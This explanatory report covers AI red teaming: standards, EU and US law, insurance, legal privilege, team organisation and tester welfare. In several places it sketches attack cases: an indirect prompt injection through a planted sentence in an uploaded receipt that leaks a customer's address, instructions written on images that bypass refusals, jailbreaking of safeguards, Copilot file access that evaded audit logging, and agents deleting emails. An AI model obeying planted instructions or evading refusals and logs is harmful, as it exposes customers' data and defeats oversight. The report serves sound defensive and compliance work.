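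Conforming to the standard does not require following the guide, which the standard lists among references that "may be useful". The guide's further reading includes the NCSC's guidelines and a companion guide from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, which has an annex on technical testing. Alongside its advice on red teaming, the guide lists the paper *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, whose subtitle asks whether the practice is a "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?"

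### NIST's suggestions

NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI mentions red teaming repeatedly, but only in its voluntary "suggested actions". NIST phrases these actions as commands, which may be why people mistake them for requirements when they are quoted outside the table. Action MP-2.3-005, for instance, begins "Implement plans for GAI [generative AI] systems to undergo regular adversarial testing". Every numbered action is voluntary, including MS-2.7-007 and MS-4.2-001, which also deal with red teaming and adversarial testing.

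NIST also warns that an action may be relevant to developers but not to deployers, and it lists the kinds of work each group of actions relates to. For MP-2.3-005, which suggests regular adversarial testing, the list covers AI development, domain experts, and testing and evaluation, but not deployment. A retailer that only deploys a model could reasonably conclude that this suggestion is mainly for the AI company, although that would be unwise if the retailer has built its own tools and search function around the model.

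Deployment is on the list for MP-5.1-005, which suggests "adversarial role-playing exercises, GAI red-teaming, or chaos testing" to find unforeseen failures. Chaos testing means deliberately breaking parts of a system to see how the rest copes. An organisation can follow this suggestion completely without doing any red teaming, because the options are joined by "or".

NIST labels its suggested actions by risk, and both of these actions are labeled "Information Security". Several other actions that mention red teaming are labeled for harmful bias or for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Counting the profile's mentions of red teaming would therefore exaggerate how much of its advice is about protecting customer records.

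Two further suggestions imply that red teaming should follow an assessment of risk. NIST advises organisations to identify the uses and contexts where exercises such as red teaming "would be most beneficial" (MS-1.1-008), and to prioritise structured public feedback exercises according to estimated risk (MP-5.1-004). NIST classes red teaming as one of these feedback exercises, so an organisation that follows both suggestions will assess its systems first and use the results to decide where to red team. The profile also suggests listing all generative AI systems in an inventory (GV-1.6-001) and modelling threats (GV-3.2-005).

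MS-1.3-003 suggests checking that the people who conduct these exercises are not directly involved in developing the same model. The European standard recommends "independent security testers" without defining independence, and its guide interprets this for the chatbot as external accredited testers. A retailer that used its own security staff from outside the development team would meet the American suggestion but probably not the European recommendation.

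The profile goes further than the European standard on what to do with test results. It suggests setting minimum thresholds in advance for a "go/no-go" decision on deployment, sharing test results with the people who can approve a release, and having a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk is unacceptable. The profile doesn't label the suggestion about thresholds as relevant to information security, but the retailer could still use it. It could decide before the test that the assistant will not launch if anyone obtains another customer's address. That decision is harder to make after the test, when the launch is a week away and the marketing has gone out.

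MS-2.5-001 advises against drawing general conclusions about a system from narrow, unsystematic or anecdotal assessments, and this caution applies to anyone reading a red team's report.

The profile's emphasis on testing doesn't show that NIST would put testing ahead of other security measures. The public working group that helped shape the document concentrated on governance, the origin of digital content, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure, and the suggested actions mainly address those topics. The actions follow the order of the parent framework's categories, so their position in the tables doesn't indicate priority either.

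### An international specification in progress

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have begun a document on red teaming, TS 42119-7, which is part 7 of a series on testing AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* lists it at stage 20.00, dated 15 April 2025, which means the committee has registered the project. A published document in the same series is at stage 60.60. *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body DIN, gives the same start date and assigns the work to a joint group of AI and software engineering specialists.

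The planned scope covers defining terms, choosing objectives and routes of attack, planning and carrying out an assessment, and reporting findings. It also includes recommendations for fitting red teaming into an AI system's life cycle. Agreed terms and methods could help buyers compare suppliers. But the scope describes "guidance for conducting red teaming assessments", so the document is meant to explain how to red team and is unlikely to establish who has to.

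Part 8 may matter more to organisations like the retailer. It covers systems that take in and produce text, and ISO/IEC plans to include requirements in it as well as guidance. The requirements concern assessing a system's quality, including its safety, and red teaming is one of the methods. A working group has prepared a draft, but its requirements refer to part 7, which is also unfinished. Neither document can yet support a claim that an international standard requires red teaming.

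ISO/IEC published Part 2 in November 2025. It explains how to apply an existing series of software testing standards to AI systems. Organisations can use it now to structure their testing, but it is an overview of testing in general, not a manual for attacking a chatbot.

Some official guidance starts from risk analysis instead. ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, wrote in a paper for the Paris AI summit that deploying an AI system should include a dedicated risk analysis to identify suitable security measures. A red team might be one of those measures. The agency also considers it essential to understand the system's supply chain, from computing capacity to models, software libraries and data.

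### How the documents compare

| Document | Status | Does it require a test? | Does it name red teaming? | Who should test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European standard, December 2025 | Yes, by developers before release and by system operators before deployment | No | Independent testers, as a recommendation |
| ETSI TR 104 128 | Guide, May 2025; optional | No, it gives examples of how to meet the requirement | Yes, mainly for models | External accredited testers, in the chatbot example |
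| NIST AI 600-1 | Voluntary profile, July 2024 | No, it suggests regular adversarial testing | Yes, sometimes as one option among several | People not directly involved in developing the model |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | In development | No, the planned scope is guidance | Yes, it is the whole subject | Not settled until publication |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | In development | Not settled; the plan includes requirements for assessing quality | Yes, as one method | Not settled until publication |

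None of these five documents currently requires red teaming, and none ranks it first. The guide, the NIST profile and the two international drafts mention it. The European standard, EN 304 223, does not, though it is the only one of the five that requires a test. The retailer could conform to it without hiring a red team if it tested the assistant before launch and met the requirements for an inventory, a threat analysis and limited permissions.

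## What laws, regulators, customers and insurers demand

The furniture retailer doesn't have to follow a standard unless a law, a contract or a customer requires it. Laws that mention adversarial testing mostly apply to the few companies that train the largest models. The rules that require ordinary companies to test their defences are older and cover payment cards, finance and personal data.

### The EU AI Act

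Article 55 of the EU AI Act explicitly requires developers, which the Act calls "providers", to test some language models by attacking them. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" have had to evaluate those models, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. Systemic risk means, roughly, large-scale harm that only the most capable models could cause. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

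The article sets no length, frequency or pass mark for testing, and providers can use their own staff. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes the Act's preamble, which allows "internal or independent external testing".

A Code of Practice fills in much of the missing detail. It is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign it must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute) assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. They also warned that the 10^25 threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

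Providers that sign the Code agree to:

- test their safeguards under attack, for instance by jailbreaking or retraining the model
- give the evaluation team adequate time, with at least 20 business days suggested for most risks
- give the team suitable access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards
- bring in qualified outside evaluators as well as their own.

A provider can skip outside evaluators if the model is no riskier than one that already counts as safe. It can also skip them if it finds nobody qualified after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the model again.

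The Code names red teaming only as one example of a method for evaluating models, alongside benchmarks and simulations. But it is hard to see how a provider could test its safeguards against jailbreaking without doing something very close to red teaming.

The Code names four risks that every signatory must examine: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyber-attacks, and large-scale manipulation of people. Evaluators have to test the model the way people are likely to use it, including with its tools, so they might well include some kind of search function. They would not include the retailer's account lookup, and none of this testing is about the retailer's customers. The Code also calls for "frequent red-teaming" of the provider's networks and buildings, to stop thieves from taking the model itself.

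According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. The article lists attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes, but it mentions neither red teaming nor adversarial testing. People often read more into it than it says. The TechRadar opinion piece, for example, reads the Act as calling for adversarial testing of high-risk systems. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a summary by a German research institute, includes documented stress tests and other cybersecurity tests. That is a sensible reading, because a provider would struggle to show that a system resists attack without ever attacking it, but providers can still choose their method.

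The duty has not started yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The law postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay covers only the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, so it does not affect Article 55.

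A retailer's assistant that answers questions about orders and returns does not obviously belong in any high-risk area. But if the retailer's personnel department built a tool on the same model to rank job applicants, that tool would fall under employment, which is a listed high-risk area. The definitions in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* treat a company that puts a system into service under its own name as a provider, so the retailer would have to meet Article 15 itself for this tool, although elsewhere it would count as a deployer.

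If the retailer bought a finished ranking tool, it would have the lighter duties in the European Commission's *Article 26*, which do not include attacking the tool to test it. It would have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) matters more for the customer assistant. Article 32 requires organisations that handle personal data to have, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing whether their security measures work. This requirement applies to the retailer today, whatever the size of the model. It doesn't specify how to test, so the retailer could arguably comply by having an engineer sign in as one customer and ask the assistant for another's record.

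### Federal and state rules in the United States

Executive Order 14110 required the government to make developers of the most powerful models report their models' red-team test results, but it did not require ordinary companies to red team their chatbots. The reporting instruction lapsed when President Trump rescinded the order. In June 2026 Trump signed a new order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models (the most advanced ones), according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

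The government also makes demands as a buyer. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, in conditions like those they expect in real use. AI is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people, such as whether someone receives a benefit. A companion memorandum on purchasing extends these practices to contracts. The duty falls on the agency, so it doesn't affect companies that sell only to the public, but an agency's supplier may have to provide the evidence.

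California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the laws share a core template. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and impose their heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's starts in January 2027.

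These laws are about catastrophes. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A harm such as a leaked home address falls far outside it.

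California requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. Latham & Watkins points out that developers write this commitment themselves, and neither California nor New York requires an independent audit. But California's developers must also "comply with" the framework they publish, so a developer that promises to bring in an outside red team before every launch breaks the law if it launches without one. The law could conceivably discourage ambitious promises, since developers that promise less have less to comply with.

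Whether a company counts as a frontier developer depends on how much computing power the company itself used. A retailer that retrained a frontier model on its chat logs would presumably not count, though the wording is not entirely clear, because a model's total also includes the computing power used in its original training.

Illinois goes further by requiring large frontier developers, from 1 January 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have substantially complied with the law. DLA Piper (2026) describes the Illinois law as the only AI law in the country with such a duty. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted documents, although the developer can restrict copying and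 note-taking. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted report.

A compliance auditor looks for departures from the law's requirements and assesses the company's internal controls, and could apparently do both without red teaming the model. Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of suitable auditors at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have done an audit. The fines are also small for companies of this size. A first violation costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company in the group, and later ones cost at most $3 million.

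Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce that state's law, which expressly bars private lawsuits. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, New York's law has the same bar, but California's has no comparable statement. DLA Piper reports that a federal discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", would introduce licensed auditors for large frontier developers, and that Virginia has told officials to study a similar scheme. None of these measures requires a retailer that only deploys a model to test it.

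### Rules that set a testing floor

Other rules show how a legislature or industry body can require a whole group of companies to test. The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, applies to companies that handle card data. It isn't a law, but card companies impose it through contracts with banks, which pass it on to shops. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule covers financial companies other than banks, including retailers that issue their own credit cards.

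| | PCI DSS | DORA's threat-led test | FTC Safeguards Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to test | Companies that handle card data, except some that outsource payments | Financial firms that the authorities select | Covered financial companies, except those with data on fewer than 5,000 consumers |
| How often | Yearly, and after a significant change | At least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval | Yearly, unless the company monitors its systems continuously |
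| Who does the test | Qualified staff or outsiders, independent of the people who run the systems | Qualified testers; external ones at least every third time, and every time for the most significant banks | The rule doesn't say |
| What happens afterwards | The company fixes exploitable weaknesses and repeats the test to confirm the fix | The firm sends the authority its findings and a plan for fixing them | The company adjusts its security programme in light of the results |

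PCI DSS is the easiest to enforce because an assessor can compare the date of the last test with the date of the last major change, ask about the tester's qualifications and reporting line, and look for the repeat test. An assessor applying Article 55 of the AI Act would have to decide whether a test reflected "the state of the art", which is far more open to dispute.

DORA comes closest to red teaming in the military sense. Testers study the attackers who might target a bank, then attack its live systems for at least 12 weeks while most of the defending staff don't know it is a test. This is much longer than the 20 business days the Code of Practice suggests for evaluating a frontier model. It is also far more than a furniture shop needs, and DORA requires it only of selected firms. Other financial firms, except the smallest, must test the systems behind their critical functions every year,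 and the methods can include questionnaires and code reviews.

Even a clear rule may not cover the assistant. PCI DSS protects card data, but the retailer's account lookup returns names and addresses. If the assistant cannot reach the systems that handle cards, the retailer may leave it out of the yearly penetration test without breaking the rule. That changes once customers type their card numbers into the chat, because the logs then contain card data, which the retailer probably did not expect.

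Financial and health regulators have mostly applied existing rules to language models. New York's financial regulator requires many of the firms it supervises to have a penetration test of their information systems every year. Its October 2024 guidance on cybersecurity risks from AI explicitly added no new requirements, so it created no red teaming rule for language models. But a bank's chatbot is part of its information systems, so the bank would have trouble explaining why its testers always left the chatbot out. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends that makers of connected medical devices submit penetration test reports before approval. That would include devices that contain a language model, although the recommendation was not written with prompt injection in mind.

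As with the penetration test that ETSI's guide suggests for chatbots, testers who know little about language models could satisfy most of these rules.

### What customers and insurers ask for

A customer with enough bargaining power can demand security testing by contract even where no law requires it. Suppose a hotel chain wants to order furniture through the retailer's assistant. It could ask for "regular red teaming", but almost any testing would satisfy that clause. A more useful clause would follow the form of PCI DSS and require the retailer to test before launch and after adding any tool, use testers from outside the development team, give them the goal of obtaining another customer's records, and repeat every successful attack after the repair. The hotel chain could check from documents whether the retailer had met each requirement.

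The retailer can make the same demands of the AI company, but it has much less leverage. A large developer is unlikely to rewrite its contract for one furniture shop, so the retailer may have to settle for whatever test results the developer publishes. It should at least check that the terms of service allow it to attack its own assistant, since many providers forbid attempts to bypass their safeguards.

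Certification can spare a company from negotiating these points with each customer. AIUC-1 is a certification scheme for AI agents (systems that take actions as well as producing text) from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also offers insurance for them. Certified companies undergo adversarial testing by outsiders and repeat technical tests at least quarterly. These requirements are much stricter than any the AI Act imposes on an ordinary deployer, but they bind only companies that choose to seek the certificate. The start-up also has a commercial interest in making its certificate a condition of doing business. However, as an insurer it loses money if its tests are too weak, unlike a firm that only sells tests.

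The claim that insurers will require red teaming is still largely a prediction. At the 2026 RSAC security conference, Joey Melo, a red team specialist at the security company CrowdStrike, said he expects regulators and insurers to increasingly require adversarial testing, according to TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law* (2026). CrowdStrike sells red teaming, and the article gives no example of an insurer that already requires it for a language model.

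In other areas of security, a company can already lose its insurance over a wrong answer on an insurer's questionnaire. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US federal court to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, a manufacturer, because the company had wrongly stated on its application how it used multi-factor authentication, a second check at login. The company agreed to give up the policy. If a future form asks whether the retailer red teams its AI, it would be risky to answer "yes" after only running a free scanner and trying an old list of jailbreaks.

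### Is red teaming becoming a legal standard?

Scott Giordano, a partner at The CISO Law Firm and another speaker at the same RSAC session, made a stronger claim, that red teaming "is rapidly becoming a legal standard". TechTarget's article acknowledges that the law doesn't always require red teaming, and cites no court ruling in support of his claim. The session's description on Sessionize, a website for conference speakers, opens with the question of whether red teaming has become a legal mandate, but ends with a promise to discuss "the emergence of red teaming as a legal mandate". It also lists David Patariu, another of the speakers, as a partner at Giordano's firm. Lawyers who advise security chiefs stand to gain if those chiefs worry about a new legal duty, although they may also notice such a duty emerging before others do.

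Giordano's claim is most plausible as a prediction about negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. In a 1932 case, a storm sank barges whose tugboats had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios for this purpose at the time, but a US appeals court held the tugs' owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could reason the same way about red teaming without new legislation, even if most retailers had never heard of it.

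At RSAC, Patariu pointed to reports of AI agents deleting emails, said such problems are publicly known, and asked whether companies test for them. A company has more trouble calling an accident unforeseeable if similar accidents have been in the news. Patariu also said that a business has to test how securely a model performs inside its product, which makes the deployer responsible as well as the developer.

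But the same law may favour cheaper precautions. The judge in the tugboat case, Learned Hand, later proposed that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. In the worked example earlier, narrowing the assistant's permissions cut the expected loss by 80%, possibly for very little money. A customer whose address leaked would probably find it easier to fault the retailer for leaving an old shared account open than for not hiring a red team. (The example counted the retailer's losses, and a court would look at the customer's.)

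The customer would also have to show that the missing test caused the harm, normally by proving that this was more likely than not. The weaker red team in the example found half the faults, and the retailer fixed half of those, so the test had only a one in four chance of preventing the leak. The retailer could argue that skipping it made no difference. That defence would fail if a competent team would have found the fault nine times out of ten and a reasonable retailer would have fixed it.

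### Privilege, and findings left unfixed

The RSAC speakers agreed that a company in legal trouble needs records of its testing. Patariu said regulators and boards will want to see what the company did and how it dealt with the results, and that scattered tickets and vague memories will not satisfy them. Melo advised buyers to ask a red team for sample reports before hiring it.

The same records can help the other side in a US lawsuit, where each party can usually demand relevant documents from its opponent. Attorney-client privilege exempts confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. Kip Boyle, founder of the consultancy Cyber Risk Opportunities, warned that copying lawyers into emails is not enough to create privilege. Patariu said that testers can't claim it on their own, and that claiming it after an engineering team has finished the test looks like an attempt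 to hide documents. He recommended taking legal advice before the test starts. *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, by Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, describes lawyers taking part in hands-on red teaming.

Involving lawyers from the start may not protect a red team's report from disclosure in a lawsuit. In 2020 a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security company's report on a data breach, although the bank's lawyers had commissioned it. The court was not persuaded that the report would have been much different if the bank had not expected lawsuits. The retailer Target was allowed to withhold most of its documents in 2015, after it ran one breach investigation for the business and a separate one for its lawyers. Both cases were about investigations after an attack. A red team exercise repeated before every launch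 looks even more like ordinary business, so its report is probably harder to protect.

Privilege can also conflict with the advice to keep good records. If the retailer shows a regulator a privileged report to prove that it took care, most US courts will not let it claim privilege against anyone else, including the customer who is suing. The retailer may therefore want an ordinary technical report it is willing to show anyone, and separate confidential legal advice about what the findings mean for its liability.

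Boyle thought attorney-client privilege mattered most when a company decides not to fix something its red team found, because the finding could become a "smoking gun" in a later lawsuit. Suppose a retailer's testers report an old shared account in March, and it is still open when an attacker uses it in September. The retailer can no longer say it did not know about the account, and has to explain why it did nothing for six months. Privilege would not fully solve this problem, since it protects what the company and its lawyers said to each other, and a customer's lawyers can still ask the engineers what they knew about the account.

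## Who does the testing and where they sit in the organisation

A company that needs evidence of testing can employ a central red team, put testers inside its product groups, hire an outside firm, reward members of the public for finding flaws, or give its developers an automated testing tool.

| Arrangement | Main cost | What the testers can reach | Independence | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
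| Central in-house team | Salaries all year round | Code, logs and internal tools, if the product groups cooperate | Separate from the product group, but on the same payroll | Companies that often release or change AI products |
| Testers inside a product group | Part of the engineers' time | Everything about one product | Low, because they share a manager and a deadline with the builders | Any company, for routine checks |
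| Outside firm | A fee for each exercise | Whatever the contract allows | No stake in the product, but the client chooses and pays the firm | Companies with few AI products, and large ones that need specialists |
| Bounty or public exercise | Rewards, and staff to read the reports | Usually what any user can reach | High, although the company decides which reports to accept | Companies with staff to sort reports and fix flaws |
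| Automated tool run by developers | Staff and computing time; some tools are free | Whatever the developers connect to the tool | Low, because the developers choose the tests | Any company, for repeated checks |

An outside firm would probably suit the furniture retailer best. Suppose a full-time tester costs $150,000 a year in pay and overheads (another invented figure). That would buy nearly four of the $40,000 exercises from the earlier example, and one assistant is unlikely to need that many. A company with a dozen assistants that change every month would do better with its own team. Its testers would also remember things that an outside firm would have to rediscover, such as which old accounts are still open.

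In-house teams are often small. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or closely related work. Ten of the 13 who gave a team size worked in teams of ten or fewer, and the largest team had 50 people. Microsoft had 400 people working on responsible AI in 2023, according to The Star's *Microsoft boosts responsible AI team from 350 to 400 personnel* (2024), but that figure includes everyone responsible for keeping its AI products safe, not just red teamers.

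Even very large companies hire outsiders for knowledge that their own staff lack. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* says that over the past year the company worked with ten firms with general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in areas such as biological and cyber weapons. In July 2026 Microsoft also announced an External Red Team Alliance with universities. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that no single internal team can fully supply the specialist, linguistic and regional knowledge that testing requires.

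One group in the alliance received $25,000, according to NYU (2026), but this was a gift to support research, so it is a poor guide to the price of a test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* reports that the gifts to 18 university laboratories carry no conditions. That helps the laboratories stay independent, although one that hopes for a second gift might still hesitate to embarrass the donor.

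A company pays a bounty only for results, but somebody has to read all the reports, including the mistaken ones. Microsoft processed over 11,000 submissions to its Security Response Center in 2025. Outside researchers can find flaws that insiders missed. Some discovered that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot assistant to open files without leaving the usual entry in the audit log. Microsoft fixed the logging, searched over 90 million security logs and found no evidence of harm to customers. The furniture retailer could not invite strangers to look for real customers' addresses, so before offering a bounty it would have to build a copy of its assistant with invented customers.

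Automated tools are the easiest to start using. Red Hat describes a system in which a single command generates attacks, runs them and checks how well the guardrails respond, and says teams can use it without deep security expertise. According to IT Brief UK, Microsoft's RAMPART turns a red team's findings into tests that developers can rerun, much as NVIDIA does with garak.

### Microsoft's AI red team

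Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, when the work mostly involved conventional security flaws and attacks on older machine-learning models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. Models made up 24% of the products, and the rest were apps and features (45%), plugins (16%) and copilots (15%), according to the security news site SC Media.

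The team has since become busier. It carried out 67 operations in 2024, according to the technology news site DIGIT, and more than 100 in 2025, according to Microsoft. But the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release in the year to June 2026. Although the periods differ and one operation can cover several products, the central team can't have attacked more than a small fraction of those products and features. Microsoft uses the team for new, high-impact technologies and gives product groups guidance for their own baseline tests.

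Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, shows how Microsoft divides the work. The red team helped the company's reviewers identify the main risks, including indirect prompt injection. The group that built Cowork then ran its own tests and added safeguards. For example, Cowork needs the user's permission before it sends or changes anything, and it has no more access to data than the user does.

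The red team records each attack in a standard form. Applied to the retailer's assistant, the form might look like this:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| System | The customer assistant, with its search function and account lookup |
| Actor | A dishonest customer |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Indirect prompt injection: upload a "proof of purchase" with a planted sentence, then have an employee ask for a summary of open claims |
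| Weakness | The model follows the planted sentence, and the claims feature runs under an account that can read every record |
| Impact | The assistant discloses another customer's address |

The "procedures" are the steps someone else would need to reproduce the attack. Where possible, the team also matches its tactics and techniques to ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogues of attack methods from the non-profit MITRE. The actor does not have to be hostile. In one operation, the testers played distressed users to see how a chatbot would respond to someone who had lost a relative or talked about self-harm.

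Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend choosing the impact first, working backwards to the attacks that could cause it, and trying simple attacks before sophisticated ones. For instance, a model that accepts images usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on a picture. In another operation, the testers found that a video-processing application had a flaw unrelated to the language model, an outdated component through which an attacker could potentially reach internal systems.

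Manual testing alone became impractical as the number of products grew, so the team built PyRIT, a free toolkit that rewrites prompts, runs attacks over several turns and scores the replies. A model may refuse a request once and grant it the next time, so PyRIT can also repeat an attack many times to give a rough estimate of how often the model fails.

The team still relies on people to choose the risks, design attacks on whole systems and recognise new kinds of harm. Models can score replies for hate speech or explicit sexual content well enough, but are less reliable in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where the team has called in specialists. Cultural knowledge matters too. When the team tested one model in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, the model's safety training carried over surprisingly well from English, but the team says less widely used languages need more research.

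All the paper's authors work at Microsoft, and they chose which cases to publish. They don't say how many weaknesses the team found or how many the product groups fixed, so the paper is better evidence of how the team works than of how much safer its work makes the products.

NVIDIA describes a more direct link between testing and release. It has one red team for language models and another for AI more broadly, and both look for problems in its models and infrastructure that earlier checks missed. If a model doesn't perform as expected, NVIDIA postpones its release until developers have improved it. The results also go into the model's documentation. The company doesn't say how often it has postponed a release, or who makes the decision if the product group disagrees.

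### What testers in China told researchers

*Organization Matters* is less flattering than the two companies' accounts of themselves. Ren and colleagues interviewed five internal red teamers, three engineers who did red teaming alongside their main job, a product manager, two outsourced testers, five university researchers and an outside expert on risk management. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year.

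The interviewees disagreed about what the job was. The two outsourced testers described simulating hackers and looking for security flaws, including ordinary ones. Others talked more about preventing harmful content or judging how systems and users react. Some jobs were so narrow that the people doing them would not be looking for problems such as a leaked address. At a social media company, four people divided up a list of keywords and checked that an automatic commenting system did not produce them. The risk expert tested a government chatbot against a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms.

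Several interviewees worked as both attackers and defenders. In a day, one tester would research new threats, simulate attacks, write a report and suggest improvements. Where the teams were separate, the defenders usually had more people and more authority. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Elsewhere, the whole red team was four part-time interns.

Testers often arrived too late to change much. Eleven interviewees said red teaming started after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes started just before release. One outsourced tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

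The other outsourced tester worked on a weather prediction system. His team got in through a backdoor and paused the sensors connected to the AI. The team had also made the system produce fake disaster reports. The leaders at first thought these might be good publicity on social media, but later they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defenders could not repair it.

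The study's most striking stories of pressure came from outsourced testers, even though companies often hire outsiders because they expect them to be harder to silence. An outside firm has no stake in the product, but it may hope to be hired again. If the furniture retailer hires a firm, it should make clear that payment does not depend on the results and that the firm will report directly to somebody outside the project.

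Interviewees described other obstacles besides pressure from above. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, because regulators were unlikely to single it out. Another interviewee said that testers who know how a model was trained tend to attack it in predictable ways. The risk expert's manager told testers to invent new attacks because engineers would already have defended against the published ones. It is dangerous to assume that those defences exist, and an automated tool could test many of the published attacks fairly cheaply.

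Ren and colleagues propose involving red teamers throughout development, so that they find flaws before repairs become expensive. They also propose giving red teamers more contact with users. In interviews, testers gave vague answers when asked whom they were protecting. The proposals are sensible, but the interviews do not test whether they work.

The study is small, covers one country, and mostly records what testers think of their managers. A leader who stopped a test may have had a good reason that the tester never heard. The study also excluded two people who tested AI for textile production, because their work did not concern harm to users from AI-generated content, so it is more informative about testing for harmful content than about testing for data theft. It shows that organisations can obstruct a red team in these ways, but not how often they do.

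### What gives a red team influence

A tester whose manager loses a bonus if the launch slips has a reason to keep quiet about flaws. The retailer's testers should report to somebody who is not responsible for the launch date, such as the head of security. Microsoft has a council of senior executives that meets every quarter to oversee responsible AI, and its responsible AI leaders regularly meet a committee of the board. Directors can learn from such meetings that a product group keeps ignoring findings, but quarterly meetings are too infrequent for deciding whether an assistant launches on Monday.

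Somebody also needs the authority to delay the launch, though it doesn't have to be the red team. If testers alone could block a release, product groups might narrow the scope of the tests or hide awkward features. The retailer could instead give the decision to an executive outside the project, and require anyone who overrules that person to record the reason in writing. This doesn't guarantee a good decision, but an executive may think harder before signing a document that a customer's lawyers could read.

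Microsoft's red team only identifies risks and leaves the fixes to the product groups, which have the resources to develop them. This makes sense because the people who built a feature usually know best how to change it, and the testers don't have to defend repairs of their own. In a small company, the same engineer may have to do both jobs, as some of the interviewees in China did. A colleague should then check the repair.

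Before the test begins, a company should also set aside money and staff for repairs, as the weather system shows. If the retailer's red team finds that the claims feature runs under an old shared account, the engineers who maintain the assistant may have no authority to change it, so the retailer needs to know in advance who has that authority.

### Protecting the testers

Much of the security testing of the retailer's assistant would not be upsetting, because it would involve only made-up names and addresses. Content testing can be far worse. Testers may have to play a violent extremist or an abuser until the model produces something vile, then document it and start again.

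*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares red teaming with content moderation, in which people review disturbing posts for social media companies. Moderators have reported nightmares, depression and intrusive thoughts. Red teamers have an additional burden because they help to create the material. In an earlier interview study, red teamers reported similar symptoms, as well as guilt about what they had asked the model to do. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares red teamers with emergency responders, journalists and police investigators, who are also repeatedly exposed to distressing events.

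Testers may feel guilty about mistreating a program even when they know it is not a person. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner whenever she answered wrongly. Participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she was not real. The effect was weaker but still present when she communicated only by text. The experiment shows that simulated cruelty can cause stress at the time, but not that red teaming causes lasting illness.

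Not everyone finds the work distressing. Anthropic paid people to attack its models and review the results, and *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that the reviewers generally enjoyed the task. People who disliked the work may have stopped, however. The company paid for time rather than setting quotas, suggested that participants alternate with less harmful tasks, and surveyed reviewers about their well-being. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that testers need mental health support and must be able to disengage when they need to.

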